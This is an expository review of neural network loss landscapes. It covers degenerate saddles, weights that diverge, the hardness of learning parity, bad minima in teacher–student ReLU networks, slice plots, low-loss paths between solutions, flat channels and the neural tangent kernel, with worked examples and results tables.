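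Many saddles of network losses are degenerate, and the escape theorems do not cover them. The function w³, for example, has a degenerate saddle at 0. Gradient descent with small steps converges to it from every small positive start, so a random start has a nonzero probability of getting stuck.

A linear network with three layers and one unit per layer shows how a degenerate saddle slows training. With input 1 and target 1, its loss is

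(xyz − 1)² = 1 − 2xyz + x²y²z².

At the origin every second derivative is zero, so there is no downward curvature, although the loss does fall when x, y and z all increase together. If all three start at a small positive value s, gradient flow gives ds/dt ≈ 2s². In the two-weight network, ds/dt ≈ 2s, so s grows exponentially. Starting from s = 0.01, the weights take about 2 units of time to grow to near 1 with two layers, 50 with three, and 170,000 with five.

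Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, determined which critical points of a deep linear network are global minima, strict saddles or degenerate saddles. Every saddle is strict in a network with one hidden layer, but deeper networks have large sets of both kinds. At each degenerate saddle, the network computes the best linear map of some rank below the maximum the network can reach. The loss at these saddles takes only as many different values as the narrowest layer has units, and training may pause at these values. Strict saddles can have the same loss, so the loss alone is not enough to predict how long a pause will last.

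In a small experiment, they also trained a five-layer linear network to fit random input–output pairs. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Each run started near a saddle, at a distance of about a tenth of the saddle's norm. Adam soon left the strict saddles but usually needed many passes through the data to escape the degenerate ones.

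Depth can also cause exponential delays from a standard random start. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with k layers of one unit each. One example has the loss (w₁w₂⋯w_k + 1)², which has no bad local minima. But the derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to the product of all the others. If the weights start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1, their average absolute value is about 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average size of about 10⁻⁵. Shamir proves that the gradient remains exponentially small throughout a region around the start, so the number of steps grows exponentially with k.

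Starting all the weights near 1 does not help when the target is negative. The weights shrink together, their product falls close to zero, and training makes little progress until one of the weights becomes negative. Shamir also trained networks with 25 units per layer and between two and eight layers, and in some of these settings the number of steps again appeared to grow exponentially with depth.

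Width can remove the delay. An earlier proof shows that gradient descent trains deep linear networks in polynomial time from a standard random start if the layers are wide enough. Achour and colleagues reinterpret it as showing that gradient descent meets no degenerate saddles along its path, even though the wide network still has them.

### When the loss falls but the weights run away

The escape theorems also assume that training converges to some point. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is usually a safe assumption in machine learning, because the loss typically grows without limit as the weights do. But network losses do not always grow this way. For example, the loss (vw − 1)² is zero everywhere on the hyperbola vw = 1, however large v becomes.

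Liang and colleagues give an example of a path along which the loss falls for ever towards a poor value. In the three-layer loss (xyz − 1)², take

(x, y, z) = (−1/k, √k, 1/k), for k = 1, 2, 3, ….

The product xyz is −k^(−3/2), so the loss is (1 + k^(−3/2))². It is 4 at k = 1, about 1.27 at k = 4 and about 1.002 at k = 100. The loss keeps falling towards 1 as y goes to infinity, although the global minimum is 0. Every local minimum of this loss is global, so a theorem about local minima does not rule out such a path.

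Gradient flow does not follow this path, however. It changes x², y² and z² at the same rate, so y² − x² stays constant, while along the path that difference grows roughly like k. If y went to infinity, x and z would too, and the loss would grow without bound instead of falling. From a point on the path with k above 1, the flow converges to a strict saddle where x and z are 0, and a slight disturbance lets it escape. The example exposes a gap in the argument from landscape to convergence, but it does not show that training fails. Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether practical training, with its carefully chosen starting values, ever diverges in this way.

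In some non-linear networks the weights do diverge, and this can be a sign of success. *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) considers polynomial targets of degree two or more. With a large enough network and dataset, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so there is no global minimum. Once gradient flow brings the loss below a certain threshold, the weights grow without limit and the loss tends to zero. In experiments with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the weights also grew as the loss fell.

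*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) finds that the landscapes of fully connected layers contain many long channels leading to local minima at infinity. These channels run almost parallel to the lines of saddles that appear when a neuron is duplicated. *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity* (2023) notes that the usual tools for finding minima, the gradient and the Hessian, cannot detect minima at infinity even in simple cases, because they describe the loss only at finite points.

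### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn

The difficulties so far come from the loss function or the starting point, and a better method might avoid them. Some targets, however, are hard for gradient descent whatever the network. The standard example is parity. The parity function for a subset of n input bits is 1 if an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Michael Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn an unknown parity function using only approximate averages over the inputs, and a gradient is such an average.

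A short calculation explains why. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. With the squared loss, the target y affects the derivative with respect to a weight only through the average of y·g, where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. There are 2ⁿ parity functions, and any two are uncorrelated, so the squares of the averages of y·g, summed over all parity targets y, equal the average of g². For a randomly chosen parity function, the average of y·g is therefore typically smaller than the typical size of g by a factor of 2^(n/2).

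With 100 bits, this factor is about 10¹⁵. The gradient is almost the same whichever parity function is the target, and estimating the difference by sampling would take roughly 10³⁰ examples. This limits gradient methods, but an algorithm that treats each example as a linear equation modulo 2 can find the subset quickly.

Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Any lower bound on training time that assumed the hypothesis is no longer supported, but Kearns's theorem does not assume it, and NP-hardness results such as Blum and Rivest's assume only that P and NP differ.

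In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Zach Furman and three co-workers conclude that an explanation of training is incomplete if it works equally well for arbitrary targets. A ReLU network whose width is proportional to n can represent every parity function on n bits, yet gradient descent cannot learn the class efficiently. So no correct theorem can guarantee that gradient descent quickly learns every target that such a network can represent. Since networks do learn many practical targets, those targets must have some property that parity lacks, and a complete explanation must include that property.

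They argue that the usual simplified models of networks cannot even pose the problem. Deep linear networks represent only linear functions, which include no hard targets of this kind. A kernel method makes predictions of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are training examples and k is a fixed measure of similarity. Computing a prediction therefore takes about as much work as learning the function did. If a target needs exponentially many examples, the resulting formula is exponentially long. A kernel method thus cannot contain a function that is quick to evaluate but slow to learn, whereas a neural network can. The argument applies to the neural tangent kernel as well.

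The difficulty of learning parity is compatible with the random-label experiments, in which networks fitted arbitrary labels, because the loss measures different things in the two cases. Parity is hard when the loss is an average over all 2ⁿ inputs and the network is far too small to memorise them. On a limited training set, a large network can fit parity labels in the same way as random ones, without learning parity. The theorems for very wide networks also allow any labels, but the required width grows with the number of examples, so covering all 2ⁿ inputs would take an exponentially wide network. An explanation of how networks fit a limited training set may therefore hold for arbitrary labels. The parity objection applies to theories that are also meant to explain how a network of moderate size finds a function on all its inputs.

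### Parity without bad minima

Furman and colleagues tested whether bad local minima explain why gradient descent fails on parity. They used a tree tensor network, a model where they could prove what the loss landscape looks like. It replaces the chain of matrices in a deep linear network with a tree. Each node holds an array of trainable numbers and combines the vectors from the nodes below it by an operation that is linear in each vector separately. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents 1, a node with a 2 × 2 × 2 array can act as any logic gate with two inputs. A tree of n − 1 gates, each of which computes the parity of its two inputs, computes the parity of all n bits.

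The main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum is global, for every target the tree can represent, including parity. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight network, this means v and w have the same absolute value. Gradient flow preserves the condition, and a penalty on the squares of the weights pulls training towards it exponentially fast, but an ordinary random start meets it only approximately. Even without the condition, the landscape has no bad valleys. Furman and colleagues checked the main theorem with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof.

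The theorem fails without the minimum-norm condition. In one counterexample, the network has reproduced two of the target's three terms and has extra weights that do not affect its output. Small changes that add the missing term, by an amount of order t³, also make these extra weights produce errors whose squares are of order t². For small t the squared errors outweigh the gain, so the network is at a bad local minimum. Other counterexamples cover trees that cannot represent the target, losses other than the squared error, and connections that form a ring.

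The proof of the theorem finds a path of decreasing loss from every bad minimum-norm critical point, but the loss can decrease extremely slowly at first. At such a point, a connected group of N nodes uses only part of the capacity of the links between them. A new signal on one of these links has no effect unless the nodes at both ends change, so all N nodes must change together. Changing each by an amount t changes the output and lowers the loss by amounts of order tᴺ. When N is more than 2, the loss has no downward curvature along this path.

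For parity on all n bits, the calculation can be made explicit. Set every entry of every array to 1/2, so that the network treats odd and even as equally likely for every input. Each node at the bottom of the tree then ignores the two bits it receives. Parity is uncorrelated with any function that ignores even one bit, so a change to the weights can start to match parity only if it alters all n/2 bottom nodes and the top node at once. Within a small distance r of this saddle, the loss can fall by at most

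C·r^(n/2 + 1),

where C does not depend on r. At a strict saddle, the fall is of order r². With 64 bits, the exponent is 33. Furman and colleagues suspect that the saddle is even flatter than this bound implies, and checked their conjecture numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

This establishes that a landscape can be free of bad minima and still contain a hard-to-learn target. It is weaker evidence about what makes parity hard, because the bound applies to one saddle for one parity function, while Kearns's theorem covers the whole class of parity functions on unknown subsets. The bound also doesn't imply that training from a random start passes near that saddle. Furman and colleagues conjecture that hard targets are linked to very flat saddles.

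Random noise in training might shorten the time spent near such a saddle. In a simplified model with equally strong noise in every direction, the time to escape a bad local minimum grows like e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the height of the barrier that training must climb and τ measures the strength of the noise. A saddle has no barrier, so this factor disappears. But the path down can still be so flat, and require such a coordinated change in the parameters, that random motion seldom finds it. How long noisy training takes to escape such a saddle remains an open problem.

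## Do real networks have bad minima, and does training reach them?

Even simple networks with natural targets can have bad local minima, and gradient descent often ends in one when the network has no more neurons than it needs to fit the target. One or two extra neurons prevent most of these failures. Image classifiers have bad minima too, but researchers found them only by starting training from unusual weights. Most of the other evidence about image classifiers comes from plots of small slices of the loss landscape, which are easy to misread.

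### Learning from a teacher network

The bad minima in wide sigmoid networks depended on targets that theorists had chosen to produce them. In a teacher–student setting, the targets come from a second network, the teacher, which has fixed weights. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the student has the same design as the teacher and at least as many neurons, it can reach zero loss, so any local minimum with a positive loss is bad.

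Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied students of the form

x ↦ Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of 1. The teacher has the same form, and its weight vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, so the results do not depend on a particular training set. Safran and Shamir proved that bad local minima exist when the teacher and the student both have k neurons, for every k from 6 to 20. When the inputs have enough dimensions, the same holds for nearly all teachers with random weights, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

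They had no formula for the critical points, so they let gradient descent find candidates and then proved that a true minimum lay close by. Suppose gradient descent stops at w. Let ε be a bound on the length of the gradient there, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At distance t from w in any direction, the loss is at least

F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

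If ε is small enough, this is larger than F(w) everywhere on some small sphere around w. The lowest point inside the sphere must then be a local minimum. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with symbolic arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. For six neurons, the minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the stopping point and has a loss of about 0.025, so it cannot be global.

To find out how often training ends at such points, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths.

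| Neurons in the teacher | Runs ending in a bad minimum, equal width (%) | Runs ending in a bad minimum, one extra student neuron (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 73.0 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 10.1 |
| 17 | 89.7 | 20.9 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 49.1 |

With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a bad minimum. But the largest student had 20 neurons, and the failure rate with one extra neuron rises steeply with size, so two may be too few for larger teachers.

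These minima are bad in the technical sense, but their loss is fairly low. With 20 neurons in each network, the average loss at the bad minima was 0.033. That is about 99 per cent lower than the loss of a network that always outputs the teacher's average output, which would be about 3.4.

### Neurons that point the wrong way

In the minimum for six neurons, five of the student's neurons compensate for one that points the wrong way, so gradient descent doesn't turn it around. If the teacher's weight vectors are the six coordinate directions, five of the student's neurons nearly match five of them. The remaining neuron should point along the first coordinate, but its weight there is −0.60. Each of the other five has an additional weight of 0.31 on that coordinate, which brings the student's total there to 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1.

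Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that the same mechanism produces families of minima. The loss depends only on the inner products of the student's weight vectors with one another and with the teacher's. Under gradient flow, these inner products follow a closed set of equations that do not involve the input dimension. The number of student neurons that point away from the teacher's determines which family a local minimum belongs to. Each family has its own loss, so the runs end at a few separate loss values rather than across a continuous range. As more neurons point away, the others must compensate more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

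Huang and colleagues solved the equations from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Student neurons pointing the wrong way at the end | 17 student neurons (%) | 18 student neurons (%) | 19 student neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |

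These categories cover only about 81 per cent of the runs with 18 neurons, but one extra neuron clearly eliminates the family with a single wrong-way neuron, while families with two or more survive. The minima in the surviving families are new arrangements rather than the old ones with an idle neuron added. This limits what one can conclude from proofs that start with known minima and widen the network. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), for example, proves that two extra neurons turn several infinite families of symmetric bad minima into saddles, and that one is enough for a particular family.

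Success rates depend on the set-up. With one extra neuron, 20.9 per cent of Safran and Shamir's runs failed for a teacher of 17 neurons, while about 41 per cent of Huang and colleagues' runs missed the global minimum. In a separate comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent with two extra neurons reached the global minimum in 77.50 per cent of runs, and in 99.48 per cent when they trained the output weights as well. Without extra neurons, about 13 per cent of runs succeeded whether or not the output weights were trained, so fixing those weights is not what traps the student. Stochastic gradient descent with small steps and fresh examples does not avoid the traps either, because it follows nearly the same path as gradient flow.

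### A bad minimum that no amount of width removes

Extra width doesn't always remove bad minima. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three neurons, which point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240° and have output weights of 1. For any student with at least three neurons, the loss has a bad local minimum at which all the student's output weights are positive. The output weights are free to vary, so this is a minimum of the full loss. The researchers developed the proof with substantial help from generative AI and checked it in Lean.

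The construction begins with a bad minimum of the three-neuron student, which they found and verified much as Safran and Shamir did. They then widen the student by splitting one neuron into copies that point the same way and share its output weight s. Take two copies with shares s₁ and s₂. If they turn by small angles δ₁ and δ₂ with s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ = 0, their first-order effects on the output cancel. To second order, the loss changes by

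c(s₁δ₁² + s₂δ₂²),

where c is a positive constant for the neuron they chose. When both shares are positive, the loss rises, so splitting the neuron has opened no way down. If one share were negative, the loss could fall and the point would be a saddle. Leaving the minimum this way requires one of the output weights to change sign first, which no small change can achieve. Zimmermann and colleagues do not estimate how often training ends at this minimum.

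They also show that a skip connection can remove such minima. The skip connection here is a trainable linear map from the input straight to the output. It helps because a ReLU is half a linear function and half an absolute value:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The loss splits in the same way. When all the output weights are 1, it is

(loss of the absolute-value parts) + (1/8)‖Σᵢwᵢ − Σₖvₖ‖²,

where the wᵢ are the student's weight vectors and the vₖ are the teacher's. Without a skip connection, the student's neurons must reduce both terms at once. With one, the linear map can cancel the second term completely, leaving the neurons to fit only the absolute values.

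Safran and Shamir's six-neuron minimum illustrates the difference. Reversing the wrong-way neuron leaves the first term unchanged, because |z| = |−z|, but raises the second term from about 0.0005 to 0.28, more than ten times the total loss at the minimum. A skip connection would remove this increase, so the neuron's direction would no longer matter.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with the skip connection, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in a single plane. The last condition excludes Safran and Shamir's teachers, but Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that it is unnecessary. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer, while the skip connections in deep image classifiers usually bypass only a few layers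 at a time. How skip connections affect the landscape of deep networks remains an open question.

### Image classifiers with a bad start

Unlike these students, a real classifier has many layers and a finite training set. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* that fully connected ReLU networks of any depth still have bad local minima, as long as some setting of the weights fits the training data better than a linear classifier does.

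Their construction makes the biases so large that every ReLU has a positive input on every training example. On those examples, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A small change to the weights keeps every input positive, so the network remains linear on the training data. If it already computes the best linear function that its narrowest layer allows, no small change can improve it. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves a related result, that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many local minima on almost all practical datasets.

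Goldblum and colleagues tested whether training reaches bad minima on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear classifier, which reached a loss of 1.57, and then initialized a multilayer network to compute approximately the same function. They also tried initial biases that were unusually large or varied widely.

| Start | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 4.5963 | 0.0061 |
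| The linear classifier's solution | 1.5702 | 1.5699 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.204 | 2.3301 |
| Random biases between −50 and 50 | 51.445 | 2.3153 |
| Random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.209 | 0.2198 |

Training made almost no progress when it started from the linear classifier's solution, and every ReLU was still active on every training image at the end. The two initializations with the largest biases led to a final loss slightly above 2.303, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. With smaller biases, Goldblum and colleagues got a poor result only after switching off momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each step over into the next.

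The run from the linear solution is the most convincing, because the theorem guarantees that bad minima of this kind exist. The runs that started with large biases ended with a small gradient and a smallest estimated Hessian eigenvalue of about zero, but a very flat region or a degenerate saddle could produce the same values.

The bad minima were also much sharper than the good ones. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 113,599 after the linear start and 24 after the ordinary one. Training may reach a sharp minimum from only a small volume of starting points, which would help explain why ordinary training misses it. But sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled, so the comparison needs care.

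Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are easy to find with poor settings, and that training usually avoids them because practitioners have refined their starting weights and optimisers over many years. If so, no theorem about the landscape alone can explain why training succeeds, since training on the same landscape reaches a loss of 0.006 from one start and 1.57 from another. Goldblum and colleagues see more promise in proofs that follow the path of training, although they consider the network widths those proofs require unrealistic.

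### The loss along a straight line

A network with a million weights has a landscape that nobody can plot in full, so researchers plot slices of it. The simplest slice is the straight line between two settings of the weights. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured the loss at

(1 − α)θ_start + αθ_end

as α went from 0 to 1, where θ_start is the random start of a training run and θ_end is its result. They tried seven models that performed well on standard tasks, including fully connected networks for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network for text. In most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. They inferred that these tasks are relatively easy to optimise.

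One exception was the CIFAR-10 network, whose line crossed a wide, low barrier near the start. Another was a generative model called an MP-DBM, whose line passed through a second minimum with a high error, although training went around it. A straight line between the results of two different runs also crossed a barrier. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the two-weight network reproduces the main features of their plots, since its loss is flat near the saddle at the origin, falls towards a solution and rises between two solutions. They also caution that they tested only successful networks, so they can't tell whether stochastic gradient descent never meets serious obstacles or works well only where there are none.

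Later networks behaved differently. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed the smooth fall for handwritten digits. But for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the loss stayed close to its initial value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, measurements at 100 points detected no decrease before the very end. (Frankle measured the loss on test images.)

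Frankle also measured the loss along straight lines from later points in training to the final weights. A barrier first appeared on lines starting at about step 16 of 62,560 for the CIFAR-10 networks and about step 256 of 112,590 for ResNet-50. It disappeared on lines starting after about 8,000 steps for VGG-16, 2,000 for ResNet-20 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. The absence of a barrier at the start of training may therefore reflect only how high the loss is there. Training still succeeded, so a barrier on the straight line does not block a method that takes another path.

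In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (2021), Vlaar and Frankle found no reliable connection between test accuracy and the shape of the loss along the line from the starting weights to the trained weights. They varied the data, starting weights, optimiser and architecture, mostly for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks were more accurate but had higher barriers when Vlaar and Frankle moved one block of layers at a time along the line. Training on less data lowered or removed the barriers but reduced accuracy.

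In one experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took runs whose line crossed a barrier and restarted training from the barrier's highest point. The loss there was higher than at a random start, but the network trained faster and ended with better test accuracy. Because they judged success by test accuracy, their results are only indirect evidence about training loss. The results still undermine the common practice of reading a smooth line as a sign that a task is easy.

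### Two-dimensional plots

Hao Li and four co-workers made the best-known pictures of loss landscapes in 2018. As Sun and colleagues describe the method, they start from trained weights θ*, choose two random directions v₁ and v₂, and plot

F(θ* + αv₁ + βv₂)

as a surface over α and β. They scale the directions to match the sizes of the network's own weights, so that networks with larger weights do not look flatter merely for that reason.

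The plot for a 110-layer network without skip connections, which is hard to train, is full of peaks and hollows. The plot for a 121-layer DenseNet, which has many skip connections and trains easily, looks like a smooth bowl. Plots of a 56-layer network at one, two, four and eight times its original width suggest that width also smooths the surface. Sun and colleagues conjecture from these observations that such slices have no bad basins for networks above some threshold width, and that the threshold is lower for networks with skip connections. The conjecture resembles the theorems on bad basins in wide networks, but it has not been proved.

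A smooth slice of the loss surface can be accurate and still hide important features. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose a network with a million weights is at a saddle where the loss has curvature −1 in 1,000 directions and +1 in the rest. The mean is 0.998, so almost every random slice would look like a bowl with a minimum at the centre, even though the loss decreases in 1,000 directions.

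A badly chosen slice can mislead even when there are only two weights. For example, the saddle of (vw − 1)² at the origin looks like a minimum in a plot along the line w = −v. A plot around the end of a successful run also cannot reveal bad minima elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 network that ended at a loss of 0.006 had another minimum with a loss near 1.57.

A rough slice is equally hard to interpret, because training can go around a hollow or a peak in directions that the plot leaves out. The contrast between the two deep networks shows that their landscapes differ near the trained weights, but not that bad minima make the first one hard to train.

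### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two training runs from different random starts end at different weights, and the loss usually rises along the straight line between them. This suggests that the weights lie in separate low-loss regions, but a curved path could still connect them at low loss. In the two-weight network, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, while their midpoint has a loss of about 0.32. The curve vw = 1 connects them, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

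Two groups, led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov, searched for such curves in practical networks. Sun and colleagues describe how Garipov's group joined two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂ by a curve with one adjustable point ψ:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

They used stochastic gradient descent to choose ψ to minimise the average loss along the curve. For a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they found a curve on which the loss was nearly constant, although the straight line crossed a barrier. Draxler's group instead minimised the highest loss on the path and found similar connections.

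Such a path shows that the two solutions are not in separate basins with high walls between them. But training had already found both solutions, so this is little evidence about whether a similar path leads out of a bad minimum elsewhere.

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks for image classification and translation, varying their size, the data and the noise in training. They often found barriers instead of low-loss paths when the networks were small or many of the training labels were wrong. In other cases, the path passed through weights with a lower error than either end, a sign that training had not reached a good solution. A barrier in these experiments is weaker evidence than a path, because Yang and colleagues searched only curves with a few bends, and a more complicated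 curve might have avoided the barrier.

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applied many of the same tests to networks that learn to solve differential equations. The loss of such a network measures how far it is from satisfying the equation. These landscapes had many of the properties known from image classifiers and looked smooth and convex near the solution. Reviewing earlier work, they also note that plots of the loss along a straight line are often smooth, but that changes to the optimiser and learning rate can systematically remove this smoothness.

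### Flat channels that look like minima

Even when training has apparently stopped, the network may not be at a minimum. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* reports that small fully connected networks often end up in long, nearly flat channels. In a channel, the input weights of two neurons become more and more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. If the shared input weights are w and the difference between the two neurons' input weights is 2εΔ, where Δ has length 1, the growing part of their joint output is

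(a/2ε)[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)],

where σ is the activation and a is a constant. As ε shrinks, this approaches a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), a linear function of the input multiplied by the slope of the activation. The two neurons together thus come to compute a function that neither could compute alone.

The loss keeps falling along the channel, but its slope with respect to the output weights shrinks like ε³, while the sharpness across the channel grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so it cannot follow the channel far. In an example with four weights, stochastic gradient descent and Adam both reached the entrance to a channel and soon stalled there.

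A stalled run of this kind is not necessarily a failure. Across the networks in the study, runs that ended in channels had losses similar to those that ended at ordinary minima. In the four-weight example, the best possible solution lies at the infinite end of a channel. Channels were more common when the target function was rough. The experiments used small networks and regression problems, so it is still unknown how often large networks enter such channels.

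To tell a channel from a minimum, the researchers alternately reduced ε by a constant factor and let gradient flow readjust the other weights. The loss fell each time, and the function computed by the two neurons approached its predicted limit. With ordinary training and a reasonable computing budget, the same networks would have appeared to be at flat local minima.

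## How does the tangent kernel guarantee that a wide network trains?

In a very wide network, each neuron's weights need to change only slightly for the network to fit the training data. The tangent kernel, a matrix that determines how quickly the errors shrink, therefore barely changes during training, and gradient descent behaves almost as it would on a linear model. Theorists have proved this for networks of finite width, but most of the proofs require far more neurons than practical networks have.

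### From weights to errors

The kernel programme follows the network's errors on the training examples rather than its weights, which landscape arguments follow. Du and Rangarajan's reason is that many settings of the weights fit the data when a network is over-parameterised, so the weights have no single point to converge to, but the predictions can converge only to the targets.

Let rᵢ = f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i, and take the loss to be ½Σᵢrᵢ². Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rate

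dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇f_θ(xⱼ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the output on example i changes at the rate ∇f_θ(xᵢ)·dθ/dt. The targets stay the same, so

drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼrⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = ∇f_θ(xᵢ)·∇f_θ(xⱼ).

For the whole vector of errors, this is

dr/dt = −Kr.

The matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a correction to the output on example j also changes the output on example i.

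Suppose there are two examples, K stays equal to [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the errors start at r(0) = (1, 0). The eigenvectors of K are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The starting vector is half their sum, and each half decays at its own rate:

r(t) = ½e^(−3t)(1, 1) + ½e^(−t)(1, −1).

The network fitted the second example perfectly at the start, but correcting the first example changed its output on the second. The second example's error reached about −0.19 at t = 0.55 before it began to shrink. At t = 2 the errors are about 0.069 and −0.066, so almost all the remaining error lies along the slow direction, (1, −1).

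If K were [[2, 2], [2, 2]], its eigenvalues would be 4 and 0, and the errors would stall at (½, −½). This happens, for instance, when two examples have the same input but different targets, which no network can fit.

In general, the squared error changes at the rate −2rᵀKr. The quantity rᵀKr is the squared length of the loss gradient, so it is never negative, and only eigenvalues at or near zero can hold the errors up. If the smallest eigenvalue of K never falls below some positive λ, then

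‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−2λt)‖r(0)‖².

This bound doesn't require K to stay constant during training, and K usually changes because the gradients depend on the weights. The bound does require over-parameterisation, because K consists of the inner products of n gradients, each with one entry per weight, and so has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are fewer weights than examples.

### Infinitely wide networks

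Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K becomes constant in the limit of infinite width. Their networks are fully connected and start with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1. Each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it, which keeps the outputs at a moderate size at any width. The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives. This excludes the ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues suspect that the theorem holds without the smoothness condition.

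As the hidden layers grow, K at the start of training converges to a fixed matrix K^∞. Although the initial weights are random, K^∞ depends only on the inputs, the depth, the activation and the variance of those weights. In this limit, K also stays at K^∞ up to any fixed training time T, as long as the errors summed over that time remain bounded. They remain bounded with the squared loss because their overall size never increases. K^∞ has no zero eigenvalue if the inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere, the activation is not a polynomial and there is at least one hidden layer. Every component of the error then decays exponentially.

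The layers below the last one also learn when the kernel is constant. Jacot and colleagues show that K^∞ is a sum of two terms, one for the weights of the last layer and one for all the layers below. The activation of any single hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many units that their combined change affects the output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reports experiments in which the changes in individual neurons vanished as width grew, but their aggregate size did not.

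The theorem requires the scaling by the square root of the width. This scaling reduces each weight's influence on the output, so Jacot and colleagues compensate in their experiments with an unusually large learning rate of 1.0, which they compare to 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

However, the theorem does not fully explain real training, because it does not give any finite width at which a network is certain to reach zero loss. It fixes the training time T first and then lets the width go to infinity.

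### A proof for finite width

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, closed this gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖReLU(wₖ·x).

Each of the m output weights aₖ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Gradient flow trains only the input weights wₖ, which start as standard Gaussian vectors. The loss is still non-convex in these weights. The inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel. The targets are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, so the theorem covers random labels.

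The tangent kernel of this network is

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (fraction of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

With infinitely many neurons, the fraction becomes a probability. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the result in closed form. If α is the angle between the two inputs, in radians, then

K^∞ᵢⱼ = cos α · (π − α)/(2π).

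For two inputs 60° apart, K^∞ has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of 1/6, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. At 1° the smaller eigenvalue is only about 0.003, because the network can hardly give such similar inputs different outputs. Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue of K^∞, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

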